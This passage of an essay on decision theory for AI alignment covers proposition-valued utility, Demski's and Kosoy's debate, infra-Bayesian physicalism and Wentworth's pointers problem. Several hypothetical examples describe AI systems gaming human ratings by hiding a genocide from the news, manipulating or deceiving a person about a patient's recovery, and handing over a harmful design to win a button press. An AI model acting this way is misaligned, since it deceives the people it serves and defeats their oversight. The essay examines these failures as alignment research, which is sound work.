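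London and Mohseni call the other condition refinement uncertainty. The agent must give some probability to every region of possible outcomes, so it can't be sure in advance what the variants will be worth, or that they will be equally good.

### The orange

London and Mohseni introduce their model with a story about an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange in the wild. Both want it, and at first they see only two possibilities, dividing it somehow or fighting over the whole orange. Any gain for one seems to be a loss for the other, and both are indifferent between dividing and fighting.

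They then think about what dividing the orange could mean. The arborist wants the seeds, to propagate the plant, and the baker wants the rind for its zest. "Divide the orange" therefore has a good variant and a bad one. London and Mohseni give only the order of the values, but these figures fit it:

| | Value to the arborist | Value to the baker |
|---|---|---|
| Fight over the orange | 0 | 0 |
| Divide it somehow | 0 | 0 |
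| Fruit to the arborist, rind to the baker | 5 | 5 |
| Rind to the arborist, fruit to the baker | −5 | −5 |

If the good and bad variants are equally probable, their desirabilities average to 0 for both people, the same as for the coarse act. But the arborist and the baker can instead agree on the good variant and gain 5 each.

Nobody could have told from the zeros that the arborist and the baker wanted different parts. If both had wanted the rind, the variants would have been worth −5 and 5 to the arborist, and 5 and −5 to the baker. Each person's average would still have been 0, but the two would still have been in conflict. London and Mohseni's bargaining theorem therefore requires some chance that the two parties weigh the parts differently. London and Mohseni also note that their result for zero-sum conflicts does not apply to games such as chess, whose rules ensure that any new move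 that helps one player hurts the other.

### Why refinement pays

The main theorem shows that if a single agent satisfies both conditions and splits one of its best acts at no cost, the expected value of its best option goes up.

To prove this, let A be a best act, so that U₀(A) is the most the agent can expect without further thought. After the split, the agent can choose the better variant, which gives it at least the larger of u₁ and u₂. The larger number is never below their weighted average, and it is above it if the numbers differ and both have some weight. By the reflection principle, the average has an expected value of U₀(A), so the expected value of the better variant must be higher than U₀(A).

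This last step needs some chance that the variants differ. London and Mohseni derive it from the assumption that u₁ and u₂ each have a continuous distribution, which is not enough, since two continuously distributed numbers could still always be equal. The theorem holds anyway, because refinement uncertainty also gives some probability to every region of outcomes, including regions where the variants differ.

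The size of the gain depends on how far apart the variants are. When they are equally probable, the better one exceeds the average by half the gap between them. For an act worth 10 that splits evenly, the pairs from the first table would give these gains:

| Values of the variants | Average | Better variant | Gain from choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 and 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
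| 40 and −20 | 10 | 40 | 30 |

An agent that thought these three pairs equally likely would expect to gain about 13 by working out which one was right. London and Mohseni also consider the case where the thinking needed for each split uses up a fixed amount of value, and each further split is expected to gain less than the one before. The agent should then keep splitting as long as the next split is expected to gain at least as much value as it uses up.

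### Can an agent foresee its discoveries?

The theorem assumes that an agent can assign probabilities to the values of distinctions it has not yet made. London and Mohseni defend this assumption by arguing that people must have some tacit estimate of what reflection will bring, because they expect to gain more from thinking about an unfamiliar problem than about a familiar one. Steele and Stefánsson likewise hold that an agent can predict that it will become more aware, and how its opinions might shift, without knowing what it will become aware of.

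The economist Piermont argues that unawareness produces its own distinct patterns of choice, and that models representing it as uncertainty will fail however complex they are. If he is right, a distribution over future values misdescribes an agent that does not suspect it is missing anything. The theorem is more plausible for agents that suspect they have overlooked something and have solved similar problems before.

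Even for those agents, the present value of an act does not indicate how much they would gain. Suppose two people both value an act at 10 and expect it to split evenly. The first expects the variants to differ by about 1, and the second expects them to differ by about 60. Both satisfy the reflection principle, but the first expects to gain about 0.5 and the second about 30. If spending an hour on thought would lose them 5, only the second should do it.

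### Can the agent choose among the parts?

The theorem also assumes that the agent can perform either variant. The arborist and the baker can decide who gets the rind, but the person who cares about Ana cannot decide that her recovery will last. "She takes the medicine in the morning" and "she takes it in the evening" may both be acts, but "she takes it and it works" is not one. London and Mohseni recognise in a footnote that an agent may be able to distinguish possibilities that it cannot choose between.

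When the agent can't choose between the parts, it has to accept their average, and it gains only if reflection leads it to switch to a different act. Suppose a person values one treatment at 10 and the next best at 9, and expects that thinking about relapses will change the first value to either 7 or 13, with equal probability. If it falls to 7, they switch and get 9. If it rises to 13, they keep the first treatment. The expected result is 11, so thinking gains them 1. This is the ordinary value of information, and it is usually much smaller than the gain from being able to choose the better part.

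### What a learner can infer

A learner might know that a person values Ana's recovery at 10 but not how the person feels about relapses. If the person's values are coherent, the probability-weighted average of the recovery's two parts, L and B, must be 10. Either both are worth 10, or one is worth more and the other less. The learner can't tell which is better or by how much. If it knows the odds and finds out the value of one part, it can calculate the value of the other.

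Assigning 10 to both parts until more evidence comes in amounts to assuming that the person does not care how long the recovery lasts. If the true values are 40 and −20, a learner that assumes this will rate a treatment that reliably produces a lasting recovery and one that reliably produces a brief recovery equally, although the person values them 60 points apart. An AI that divides the person's propositions along its own distinctions would face the same problem.

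Evidence about the spread has to come from something other than the value of R. If the person already has views about relapses, a few more questions or observed choices can supply it. If they have never considered relapses, they will have to work out their answer when asked, and may then find that recovery was not worth 10 to them after all.

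## The case for valuing propositions instead of worlds

Someone who thinks of a table as solid wood may learn that it consists of atoms, then that atoms consist of electrons and quarks, and perhaps one day that these are vibrating strings. An agent whose utility function takes arrangements of atoms as its input has a problem when it discovers what atoms consist of, because atoms are no longer the basic things in its world model. Alignment researchers call this an ontological crisis. Demski argues that valuing propositions would avoid the crisis, because the agent could still believe and want "the table is in the kitchen", whatever tables turn out to consist of.

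### Reductive utility

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski argues against reductive utility, which starts with an account of worlds. On this view, there is some basic stuff, such as quarks or strings, and a list of elementary statements about it. Each statement can be true or false independently of the others, and together they settle everything there is to know, with a possible exception, which Demski allows, for beliefs about one's own place in the universe. A world is one complete assignment of true or false to these statements.

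The view then makes utility a function of worlds. Together, the answers settle every question about value, so any moral facts must follow from the physical ones. An agent of this kind can care about things it will never observe. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't allow for that, because the AI learns to maximise a reward that depends on its observations.

The utility function must also be computable. A world can be written as an infinite string of ones and zeros, with one digit for each elementary statement. The function is computable if some program can take any such string and any margin of error, print a number within that margin of the world's utility, and stop. This requirement seems modest, because an agent has to use its utility function to make choices, and neither a brain nor a computer can use a function it cannot compute.

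Demski rejects all of this in favour of the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, which doesn't need complete worlds. Demski still calls the result conservative because it stays within orthodox Bayesian theory. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have even an approximate utility function, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

In a later comment, Demski conceded that the post had set up a false dichotomy by combining three claims. The first is that an agent can have beliefs about propositions without any underlying worlds. The second is that it can also value propositions without underlying worlds. The third is that uncomputable utility functions look strange if utility belongs to worlds, but much less strange if an agent only needs coherent expectations about propositions. Someone could accept one of these claims without accepting the others. For example,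 they could agree that Ana's recovery is a valid object of desire and still insist that every sensible set of desires is based on a computable function over worlds.

### The button

Demski's argument about computability depends on an example in which you can press a button on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whichever day you choose, and never pressing it is worth −10. Waiting one more day therefore does no harm, but waiting forever is the worst outcome.

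Write each history as a string with a 1 on the day of the press, so that 0001000… means a press on day 4. Suppose a program could compute the utility of any history to within 1. It would have to print a number near −10 for the all-zero string and stop after reading finitely many digits, say the first thousand. It would read the same thousand zeros in a history with a press on day 5,000 and print the same number, although that history is worth 10. No such program can exist, so reductive utility rules out this preference.

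An agent that values propositions never has to inspect a whole history. It needs a probability that it will ever press the button, which it can revise each day. Demski's agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that it never presses, 1/4 that it presses on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, and so on. After n days without a press, the probability of ever pressing is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), and the desirability of the agent's prospects is 20/(2ⁿ + 1) − 10:

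| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Desirability of the agent's prospects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

"I press the button today" has a desirability of 10 in every row, so the agent presses the button at once. The values in the last column approach −10, the desirability of never pressing, as Bolker's continuity condition requires.

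A defender of reductive utility could try adding a digit to the front of each history's description, 1 if the button is ever pressed and 0 if it is not, so that a program can find the utility by reading one digit. But the new code also contains the string that starts with 1 and continues with zeros for ever, in which the first digit indicates a press and no later digit records one. That string describes no possible history, but no program can rule it out by reading finitely many digits. The extra digit is also hardly an elementary fact of physics.

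The example comes from a puzzle about how an agent can predict its own future choices by logic, and Demski does not claim that the table solves it. The agent's starting probabilities are also very simple, and the daily revision could be too hard to carry out with complicated ones.

### Savage's acts

Savage's framework, unlike reductive utility, is widely used. Gaifman and Liu, in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, list its ingredients: a set of states of the world, a set of consequences, a set of acts, and a preference relation over the acts. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. Savage proved that preferences which satisfy his postulates determine a probability P for states, and that together with a utility u for consequences it ranks acts by

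value of act f = P(s₁) u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂) u(f(s₂)) + …

Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein criticised this framework in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (4 February 2025). They treat an agent as part of the physical world and want a theory that describes things as the agent sees them. They conclude that the theory must include every proposition the agent can entertain, including propositions about the agent itself (richness), and leave out whatever the agent considers impossible (austerity).

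Savage's framework violates austerity because his proof needs preferences over every function from states to consequences. The stroll example has two states, rain and no rain, and three consequences: a very comfortable stroll without an umbrella, a comfortable one with it, and a soaking. That makes nine functions, of which the walker can perform only two, leaving the umbrella at home and taking it. The other seven include an "act" that gives a soaking if the day stays dry and a very comfortable stroll without an umbrella if it rains. Ten states and ten consequences would give ten billion functions. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein mention an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it does not. An agent would have to rank this act even if it thought the connection between the weather and these outcomes absurd. Jeffrey and Bolker's agent ranks only propositions to which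 it gives positive probability.

The framework violates richness because states and acts belong to separate sets. "I take the umbrella" is not a state, so the walker has no probability for it. The agent in the button example could not start its calculation under this restriction, because it needs a probability that it will press. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can have probabilities for acts they are still deciding about. Elliott argues in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* that people can, and that these probabilities are a problem for attempts to justify the laws of probability with theorems like Savage's.

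A commenter on the post replied that Savage's terms can be read broadly. An act can be anything the agent ranks, and a state can be whatever combines with an act to produce a consequence, so a state may include facts about the agent. This answers the complaint about richness but worsens the one about austerity. If the walker's states also specify whether they take the umbrella, there are four states and 81 functions from states to consequences. Some of these functions assign a stroll without an umbrella to a state in which the walker took it.

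The same commenter objected that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework requires an agent to have more structured and theory-laden preferences than Savage's does. The objection has some merit, because an atomless algebra contains infinitely many propositions about coin tosses that no one has considered, which fits poorly with the aim of describing the world as the agent sees it.

Austerity also makes it hard to reason about what might have happened. Suppose someone enters an empty room and then learns that the other room held $100. "I should have chosen the other room" is about an event the person now knows didn't happen, so a strict form of austerity excludes it. The reply in the discussion of the post was that such remarks are often lessons for the next similar choice, though not all of them can be explained this way.

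### Kosoy's review

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy reviewed Demski's post and found the Jeffrey–Bolker framework interesting but the case for it weak. She agrees that the ontology problem is real and that it seems more natural to state preferences in terms of human welfare than of quantum fields. But she thinks the framework gives "only some hint of a solution at best". A complete solution would have to specify the language in which an agent constructs its propositions, explain how observations change their desirabilities, and include theorems showing that an agent built this way does well.

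The question about language is fair, because a Boolean algebra specifies how propositions combine but not what they consist of or how the agent recognises evidence for them. The theory partly answers the question about observations, since its rule for learning covers any proposition already in the algebra. But new physics introduces propositions that were not in the algebra, and the averaging formula leaves their desirabilities largely undetermined. Kosoy's complaint is therefore strongest for new physics, the case that motivated the argument.

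Demski's preferred answer is logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones not yet proved or refuted, and revises them as it computes. An agent may revise its expectations in any way, as long as no one can too easily find a set of bets that exploits them. The agent then has no utility function, because it treats utility as an uncertain quantity and keeps improving its estimate.

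In the simple button example, such an agent presses the button at once. But Demski acknowledges that if waiting brings some real benefit, the agent might wait forever, believing every day that it will eventually press. This belief is coherent, and no day's evidence refutes it. The agent's builders could still object strongly, and Demski treats how they could correct it as a problem for alignment research. Kosoy thinks Demski has not shown that logical induction can fill the gaps.

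She also doubts that expectations are as easy to compute as the button example suggests. In her variant, someone picks a random computer program by tossing a coin for each digit of its code, and the button is pressed on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. A program can read only finitely many digits in n steps, so anyone can calculate the chance of a press on day n by running every possibility for n steps. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program ever stops. This is Chaitin's constant, Ω, which no program can compute. The desirability of the agent's prospects is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10, so it is uncomputable too. An agent can approach it from below by running more programs for longer, but it can never tell how far off its estimate is.

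Bolker's continuity condition forces the probability of a press at some time to equal the sum of the probabilities for the separate days, so the agent can't pick that probability without adding up the days. An agent that gives up the condition may choose any figure between that sum and 1. If it chooses 1, it will stay certain that a press is coming even if none ever does, which is the endless procrastinator's mistake again. Valuing propositions therefore makes some uncomputable preferences usable, but it makes Kosoy's variant usable only if the agent accepts this kind of error.

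Kosoy also asks whether anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and would rather understand the computable ones thoroughly first. The question hardly matters for Ana's recovery, which becomes apparent within months. But some ordinary wishes resemble the button example, such as wanting humanity never to die out. A program reading the history of the future could confirm extinction but never permanent survival.

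### A utility function over computations

Kosoy's last objection is that an agent can keep its utility function through a change of physics. Her evidence is infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory she developed with Alexander Appel and explained in an interview with Filan (2022), *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of probability distributions instead of one, and chooses the option with the highest worst-case expected value. Suppose Ana's recovery is worth 10 and anything else 0. If one treatment has between a 30 and 90 percent chance of success and another has a 50 percent chance, their worst-case expected values are 3 and 5, so the agent picks the second. Kosoy uses sets of distributions because an agent that is part of the world is too small to hold an exact model of it, so a single distribution may leave out the truth.

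In the physicalist version, each hypothesis describes the universe in its own terms, which may be atoms, fields or tennis balls. It also includes beliefs about what computer programs would output and how these outputs relate to physical events. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe is running a program if and only if a different output would have made the physical world look different. For example, if someone has typed 7 × 9 into a calculator, the universe is running that computation because the display depends on the answer.

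The agent's utility depends only on which programs are running and what they output. If new physics replaces the atoms in a hypothesis with strings, the agent's values need no translation because they were never defined in terms of atoms. Kosoy's example is an agent that wants paperclips. Its designer would choose a model of physics in which paperclips are definable, and the agent would want the universe to run computations of that model with many paperclips in them.

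This supports Kosoy's claim that a utility function can still apply after a change of physics. For Ana, though, someone would have to specify which computations amount to her recovery, which is much the same work as building the recovery detector that reductive utility required. The theory also treats a thing and a simulation of it as equally valuable. When Filan asked about a quantum universe containing a simulated classical one, and the reverse, Kosoy agreed that the agent's values could hardly distinguish them. Many people who want Ana to recover would not accept a simulation of a healthy Ana as a substitute.

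In her review, Kosoy named a further drawback, the monotonicity principle, under which an agent of this kind could never prefer that a program not run. It could want Ana's happiness to exist, but it could not want her misery to end for its own sake. This is because any description of the universe might be a coarse summary of a finer one in which more programs are running, so the agent can never rule out that a given program is running. Since it plans for the worst case, it would assume that a program it dislikes is running no matter what it did. In the interview, Kosoy called the principle the weirdest and most controversial part of the theory.

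Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes this restriction with new mathematics that Ogren credits to Kosoy. The original bridge transform always allows for the possibility that every program is running. The new one assumes, roughly, that no more programs are running than the physical description requires, so an agent can conclude that some program is not running and count that as good. A drawback is that if an agent starts with no idea how programs and physics are connected, the new transform makes it certain that they are not connected at all.

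So the drawback that Kosoy named in her review no longer applies, but the commitment to computations remains. Her demand for theorems also applies to her own theory. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the theory's biggest remaining gap is the lack of an account of learning, in particular a proven limit on how much worse a learning agent would do than one that knew the truth from the start.

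### One agent whose physics changes

Suppose an agent values having a table in its kitchen and then learns about quarks. If it values propositions, it can keep "there is a table in the kitchen" and its desirability, and add propositions about quarks. It needs beliefs that relate the two, such as the probability that there is a table given a certain arrangement of quarks, and it still has to work out how much it cares about the new distinctions. But it never has to define a table in terms of quarks. Demski's argument establishes this. Infra-Bayesian physicalism doesn't refute it, but shows that there is another way for an agent to keep its values when its theory of physics changes.

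The agent can do this because the old and new propositions belong to one algebra, with one set of probabilities connecting them. Demski's argument involves only one agent. The AI trying to help Ana has its own algebra, built from sleep, mood and energy, which does not contain "Ana recovers" or any beliefs about how her recovery relates to the rest. Ogren points out that all physicalist agents define their rewards over the same domain, so it is clear what it means for two of them to have the same values. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory does not define what it means for two agents to have the same values when they value different sets of propositions.

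## The pointers problem

An AI that acts on someone else's values needs an account of what those values mean in its own terms, and Jeffrey and Bolker's theory doesn't provide one. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth studies this problem with an idealised expected-utility maximiser in place of the person. The problem arises even though this agent reasons perfectly, so human bias and inconsistency can't be the only cause.

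### A rational agent with hidden variables

Wentworth's agent has a causal model, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and probabilities for each variable given its causes. In a model of Ana, one arrow might run from "takes the medicine" to "recovers" and another from "recovers" to "smiles". The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

E[u(X) | do(a)],

where X stands for all the variables in the model, u is the utility function, and do(a) means that the agent brings a about itself instead of merely learning that it happened. Jeffrey's theory treats an act as news, and the two rules can disagree, but the pointers problem arises under either.

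Most of the variables are latent, and the agent works out parts of its model only when it needs them. Programmers call this lazy evaluation. A short program can contain a rule for producing every even number and calculate the 500th only if someone asks for it. In the same way, a brain can represent a world much larger than itself, and a person can care about people they have never thought about.

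The agent can also evaluate utility lazily. Suppose u is a sum with one term for each person alive, and the agent is deciding whether to give Ana a medicine that affects only her. If the medicine raises the expected value of her term from 4 to 8, the agent should give it to her whatever the other eight billion terms are, so it doesn't need to add them up.

The inputs to u are the true values of the variables, not the agent's estimates of them. Wentworth gives the example of hoping that someone who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life. The person who hopes this may never find out. Similarly, if you paid a company to engrave your name on a spacecraft leaving the solar system and the engraver left it off, you would have lost something you cared about without ever knowing. The agent can calculate E[u(X)], its expected utility, but it may never learn u(X).

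### What would count as a match

The pointers problem is to determine which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the agent's latent variables. Solving it also requires saying what "correspond" means and how to turn the correspondence into an objective for an AI. Wentworth chose the name because a latent variable seems to the agent using it to point to a real thing. The concept of a tree clearly does, since trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tells you about others. Even an alien with very different concepts could discover that pattern. Other concepts, such as that of a ghost, probably have no real counterpart.

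A variable in one model can match something computed from several variables in the other. Wentworth's later essay *What Is the Alignment Problem* (2025) points out that a gas still has a temperature when a physicist models it molecule by molecule. Likewise, an AI with no variable for Ana's recovery might still be able to compute an equivalent from her sleep, mood and energy.

The facts determine whether it can. The same essay describes a farmer who wants a new hen to be third in the pecking order. If the first hen pecks the second, the second pecks the third and the third pecks the first, there is no third place. In a large flock, the farmer's wish would still make sense despite a few such circles, because an approximate order is enough.

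### The dilemma

Wentworth mainly argues that an AI has a problem whether it uses a person's model or its own. Suppose the person thinks that a sleeping pill gives Ana a 60 percent chance of recovery and a daily walk a 40 percent chance. If recovery is worth 10 and anything else 0, the pill is worth 6 and the walk 4. An AI that uses the person's model will choose the pill, even if its own model predicts that the pill will leave her exhausted all day.

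If the AI uses its own model, it gets better forecasts. It predicts that the pill will bring more sleep and less energy, while the walk will bring more energy and a slightly better mood. But it cannot score these forecasts, because the person assigns utilities to recovery, which the AI's model does not contain.

Jacob Steinhardt had warned that an AI might infer the wrong values if its model of people was poor. Wentworth thinks improving the AI's model would not remove the dilemma, because the inputs to a person's values are variables in the person's own model, which the AI's designers cannot choose.

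### The hidden genocide

An AI might try to avoid the dilemma by asking people to judge the results. Wentworth imagines one that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. A few sets of pictures include mass graves, mostly in news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. Other sets show nothing wrong. With scores from 0 to 100, the result might look like this:

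| | What the pictures show | The person's score | Value if the person knew everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| No genocide | Nothing wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Genocide that reaches the news | Mass graves | 0 | 0 |
| Genocide that stays out of the news | Nothing wrong | 100 | 0 |

An AI that maximises the person's score gains 100 points whether it prevents a genocide that would have reached the news or suppresses the news of it. It therefore learns that the person prefers genocides to go unreported.

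The person could rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures of the results. Wentworth answers that this works only if the person can foresee what each action would lead to, which takes an accurate model and a lot of thought. The person's model must also include the actions. For example, a premodern thinker asked to approve a plan for genetic engineering might have had no concept to judge it by.

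As Wentworth notes, this diagnosis assumes that there is a real value that the person's score can fail to match. That is hard to doubt in the case of genocide, because the victims die whether or not anyone reports it. It is much less obvious if Ana's sleep and energy improve but her mood does not, because there may be no fact about whether she has recovered.

### The problems around it

Demski's follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* found that people were using the name for several difficulties. One, which Demski calls the problem of amplified values, is that people cannot evaluate complicated options well, so someone has to define what a better version of their judgement would be. Another, the compressed pointer problem, is that nobody can give an AI a complete description of human values, so a small amount of information has to direct it towards learning the rest. A third, identifiability,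 is that many sets of values fit the same data about a person.

Ana's case illustrates ontology mismatch, the difficulty of acting on values stated in concepts that the AI lacks. An AI told to satisfy human values while still unsure what they are may also have an incentive to manipulate people into wanting something easier to achieve.

Demski reads Wentworth's post as mainly about ontology mismatch, with some amplification mixed in. The genocide example is mostly about amplification, since the person has a good concept of genocide but cannot inspect a whole world for one. Ana's case is about mismatch. Solving one problem doesn't necessarily solve another. For example, an AI with an exact equivalent of "recovers" could still persuade the person to stop caring about Ana.

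*The Pointers Problem Distilled* uses the name more broadly, as a rephrasing of outer alignment, the problem of finding an objective for an AI that captures what people want. Demski concedes that the whole list arguably amounts to outer alignment, but prefers to reserve the name for a view of it that emphasises how to direct an AI at things that may not exist in its ontology.

### Kosoy's review

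Kosoy reviewed Wentworth's post and judged its question important but "not that novel". She compared it to the problem in de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc's agent wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms, then adopts a quantum model that may contain no atoms. De Blanc proposed translating the goal by comparing the structure of the two models. Kosoy says the main difference is that de Blanc's agent replaces its own model, while Wentworth's problem involves a user and an AI.

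The comparison is a good one because de Blanc's agent starts with no beliefs connecting the old model to the new one, so it has the same translation to do as Wentworth's AI. Its one advantage is that it has access to both models. Wentworth assumes that the AI can observe only the person's behaviour and perhaps the brain that produces it, so the AI would have to reconstruct the person's model before translating anything.

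Kosoy mainly criticizes Wentworth for treating the person's model as fixed, although people learn. She sketches an alternative in which the person has a coarse model of the things they care about and considers many detailed hypotheses about the world. Each hypothesis includes a map from its detailed states to the coarse ones, and the map must agree with how the coarse states can change over time. Each detailed state has the same value as the coarse state it maps to.

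For Ana, the coarse states might be "ill", worth 0, and "recovered", worth 10. A hypothesis about sleep, mood and energy would then assign each combination of the three to one of these states. Ana can value recovery without knowing which hypothesis is true, which explains how someone with a crude model can have sensible values about a complicated world.

Kosoy would give the AI the person's utility function and prior, the probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence. The AI could still do better than the person because it would have other sources of information and other ways to act, including a computer that lets it consider more hypotheses. But the coarse model never changes. Kosoy also leaves open what the agent should do about hypotheses that no observation can tell apart. Two of these could agree about every hour of Ana's sleep, mood and energy, yet one might count good sleep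 with a flat mood as "recovered" and the other as "ill".

### Having a concept and pointing at it

One commenter on Wentworth's post thought that language would solve the problem, because a very capable AI will understand English and people can find the variable that matches their concept by describing the concept in a sentence. Language models have since made this argument stronger. Another commenter observed in the GPT-4 era that if you ask a language model for the butter, it takes you to mean the butter on the table.

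Wentworth replied that an AI can understand what someone means without doing it. For example, an AI might be trained to maximise how often a person presses a button, and the person might promise to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still supply a design with harmful side effects that become apparent only after the person presses the button. Even if the AI has variables that match the person's concept, people must also know which variables those are or have some other way of directing the AI at them.

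The first commenter accepted this but considered it a separate problem of motivation. After a long conversation, an alien might understand human happiness as you do and still not care about it. Wentworth answered that whether a matching concept exists is only part of the pointers problem. You might influence the alien by giving it commands, rewarding examples of good behaviour, or operating on its brain. In each case you would have to make sure that the commands, examples or chosen neurons picked out happiness and nothing else.

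The post's definition supports this answer because it covers both finding what corresponds to a person's variables and turning that correspondence into an objective for an AI. The commenter's distinction is still useful, because an AI trained on human text may well have a concept of recovery that nobody knows how to make it act on. A sentence is not a complete specification either. *What Is the Alignment Problem* gives the example of asking a system to light a candle without mentioning that the rest of the house should not burn.

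In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth proposes learning enough about abstraction to search an AI's internal concepts for a suitable target, then redirecting the AI's planning towards it. The problem was still open in August 2026, when Gunnar Zarncke listed it under value learning in *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and Their Cruxes*. Zarncke treated the question of whom or what the values apply to as a separate problem, and found little research on it.

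### Valuing a fact and valuing the belief in it

Wentworth's agent has a utility function. Neither Wentworth nor Demski works out the problem for an agent with desirabilities, so what follows is an inference from Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, not a published result.

The theory makes it easy to state that someone cares about a fact and not about their own estimate of it. "Ana recovers" and "I believe Ana recovers" are different propositions, and each has its own desirability. Suppose the person expects the following if nobody interferes with their beliefs:

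| | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Ana recovers and I believe it | 0.4 | 10 |
| Ana recovers and I do not believe it | 0.1 | 10 |
| Ana does not recover but I believe she does | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ana does not recover and I do not believe she does | 0.4 | 0 |

The averaging formula gives "Ana recovers" a desirability of 10 and "I believe Ana recovers" a desirability of 8. The belief is good news because it is usually right. Suppose an AI could convince the person that Ana has recovered, whatever her condition. This would not affect her health, so her chance of recovery would stay at 0.5, and the news that the AI will do this has a desirability of 5, the same as the person's current prospects. An AI given the whole table therefore has no reason to deceive the person, but an AI given only the desirabilities of belief (8) and disbelief (2) has a strong reason to.

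Some commenters doubted that people care about such facts for their own sake. One suggested that we want our friends to be happy, and not just to seem happy, because a pretence is likely to break down eventually. The theory lets us test this by asking someone to compare "Ana recovers and I never find out" with "Ana stays ill and I never find out". No pretence can break down in either case, so a person who cares only about their own beliefs should be indifferent. Both propositions have positive probability, so both have desirabilities, even though it is odd to call them news when nobody could hear the first and still never find out.

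Other theories can draw the same distinction. Wentworth's utility function already depends on true values. Ring and Orseau argued that agents with goals about their observations will tamper with those observations. In response, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines utility over the agent's learned model of its environment. The designers describe the objects they care about, and the agent looks for objects in its model that fit the description, so success depends on finding the right match. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory adds a way to write the distinction down without complete worlds or a procedure for detecting either recovery or belief within those worlds.

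### What desirabilities leave out

A desirability is still the person's estimate. In the earlier example, the medicine had a desirability of 8 because the person thought it gave Ana an 80 percent chance of recovery. If the true chance is 30 percent, an AI that relies on the 8 will choose a poor treatment. Wentworth can at least write the real value, u(X), separately from the estimate, E[u(X)], but an atomless algebra contains nothing like u(X), because the desirability of every proposition is an average over more specific ones.

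Under the theory's rule for learning, the medicine's desirability after the person learns E equals the old desirability of "Ana takes the medicine and E". To apply this rule with the AI's knowledge, E would have to be everything the AI knows, which is a detailed description of sleep, mood and energy in its own terms. If the person's algebra does not contain that description, the combined proposition has no desirability for the person. The AI then faces Wentworth's dilemma again, because it can use either the person's values with the person's knowledge or its own knowledge without any values.

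The algebra also does not determine what "recovers" refers to. In the earlier table for Ana's medicine, we can replace "Ana takes the medicine" with "it rains in April" and "Ana recovers" with "the harvest is good" without changing any probability or desirability. The table then describes a farmer. If the original preferences satisfy the four conditions, so do the farmer's. Someone who had only the numbers could not tell whether they concerned an illness or a harvest, and so would not know how to act on them. Adding more propositions might rule out the farmer, but the conditions concern only how propositions combine and how the agent ranks them.

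If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, as Broome describes it, then "Ana recovers" refers to the set of worlds in which she recovers. But to use this definition, the AI would need a way to tell which worlds belong to the set, which is the same recovery detector that desirabilities were supposed to make unnecessary.

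## Carrying desirabilities into another agent's concepts

An AI may be able to use probabilities instead of a recovery detector that gives a verdict on every possible world. For example, it might assign a 90 percent chance that Ana has recovered, given that she sleeps well, has her energy back and says she feels fine. A formula in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory combines such probabilities with the person's desirabilities to give a value to anything the AI can describe. Using the formula for two agents is an application of their theory, not a published result, and the figure for Ana is illustrative.

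### The transfer formula

The person and the AI have separate algebras, so the first step is to combine them. The combined algebra contains all the person's propositions, all the AI's, and every proposition formed from them with "and", "or" and "not", such as "Ana recovers and she slept badly on Tuesday". Suppose one probability function P and one desirability function U cover all of it.

Let B be a proposition of the AI's, and let H₁, H₂, … Hₙ be a partition made of the person's propositions. The averaging formula, which London and Mohseni use to value an act through any partition, holds throughout the combined algebra. Applied to B, it gives

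U(B) = P(H₁ | B) U(B and H₁) + … + P(Hₙ | B) U(B and Hₙ).

Each P(Hᵢ | B) is a bridge probability, the probability that a proposition of the human's is true, given a proposition of the AI's. The values U(B and Hᵢ) are awkward, because "B and Hᵢ" mixes the two vocabularies and the person has never ranked it. The screening assumption removes them. It is the assumption that, once the human's proposition is fixed, the AI's finer distinctions make no difference to value. U(B and Hᵢ) then equals U(Hᵢ), which leaves the transfer formula:

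U(B) = P(H₁ | B) U(H₁) + … + P(Hₙ | B) U(Hₙ).

The person values Ana's recovery, R, at 10 and "not R" at 0, so the desirability of any of the AI's propositions is ten times the probability that she recovers given that proposition.

The person supplies the 10 and the 0, but nobody has yet supplied the bridge probabilities. P(R | B) is P(R and B) divided by P(B). The AI has a probability for B, but "R and B" is in neither agent's algebra. The two agents' separate probabilities limit the probability of "R and B" but usually don't determine it. If the AI's partition has m propositions and the person's has n, the known probabilities leave (m − 1)(n − 1) quantities free.

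### Two bridges for Ana

Suppose the AI divides Ana's possible futures into three states. In B₁ all her symptoms remit, in B₂ only her reported mood improves, and B₃ covers everything else. With two human propositions, two quantities are free, so many bridges fit. Here are two of them:

| The AI's proposition | Probability | First bridge, P(R given B) | Desirability | Second bridge, P(R given B) | Desirability |
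|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B₁: all symptoms remit | 0.3 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 | 8 |
| B₂: only reported mood improves | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.95 | 9.5 |
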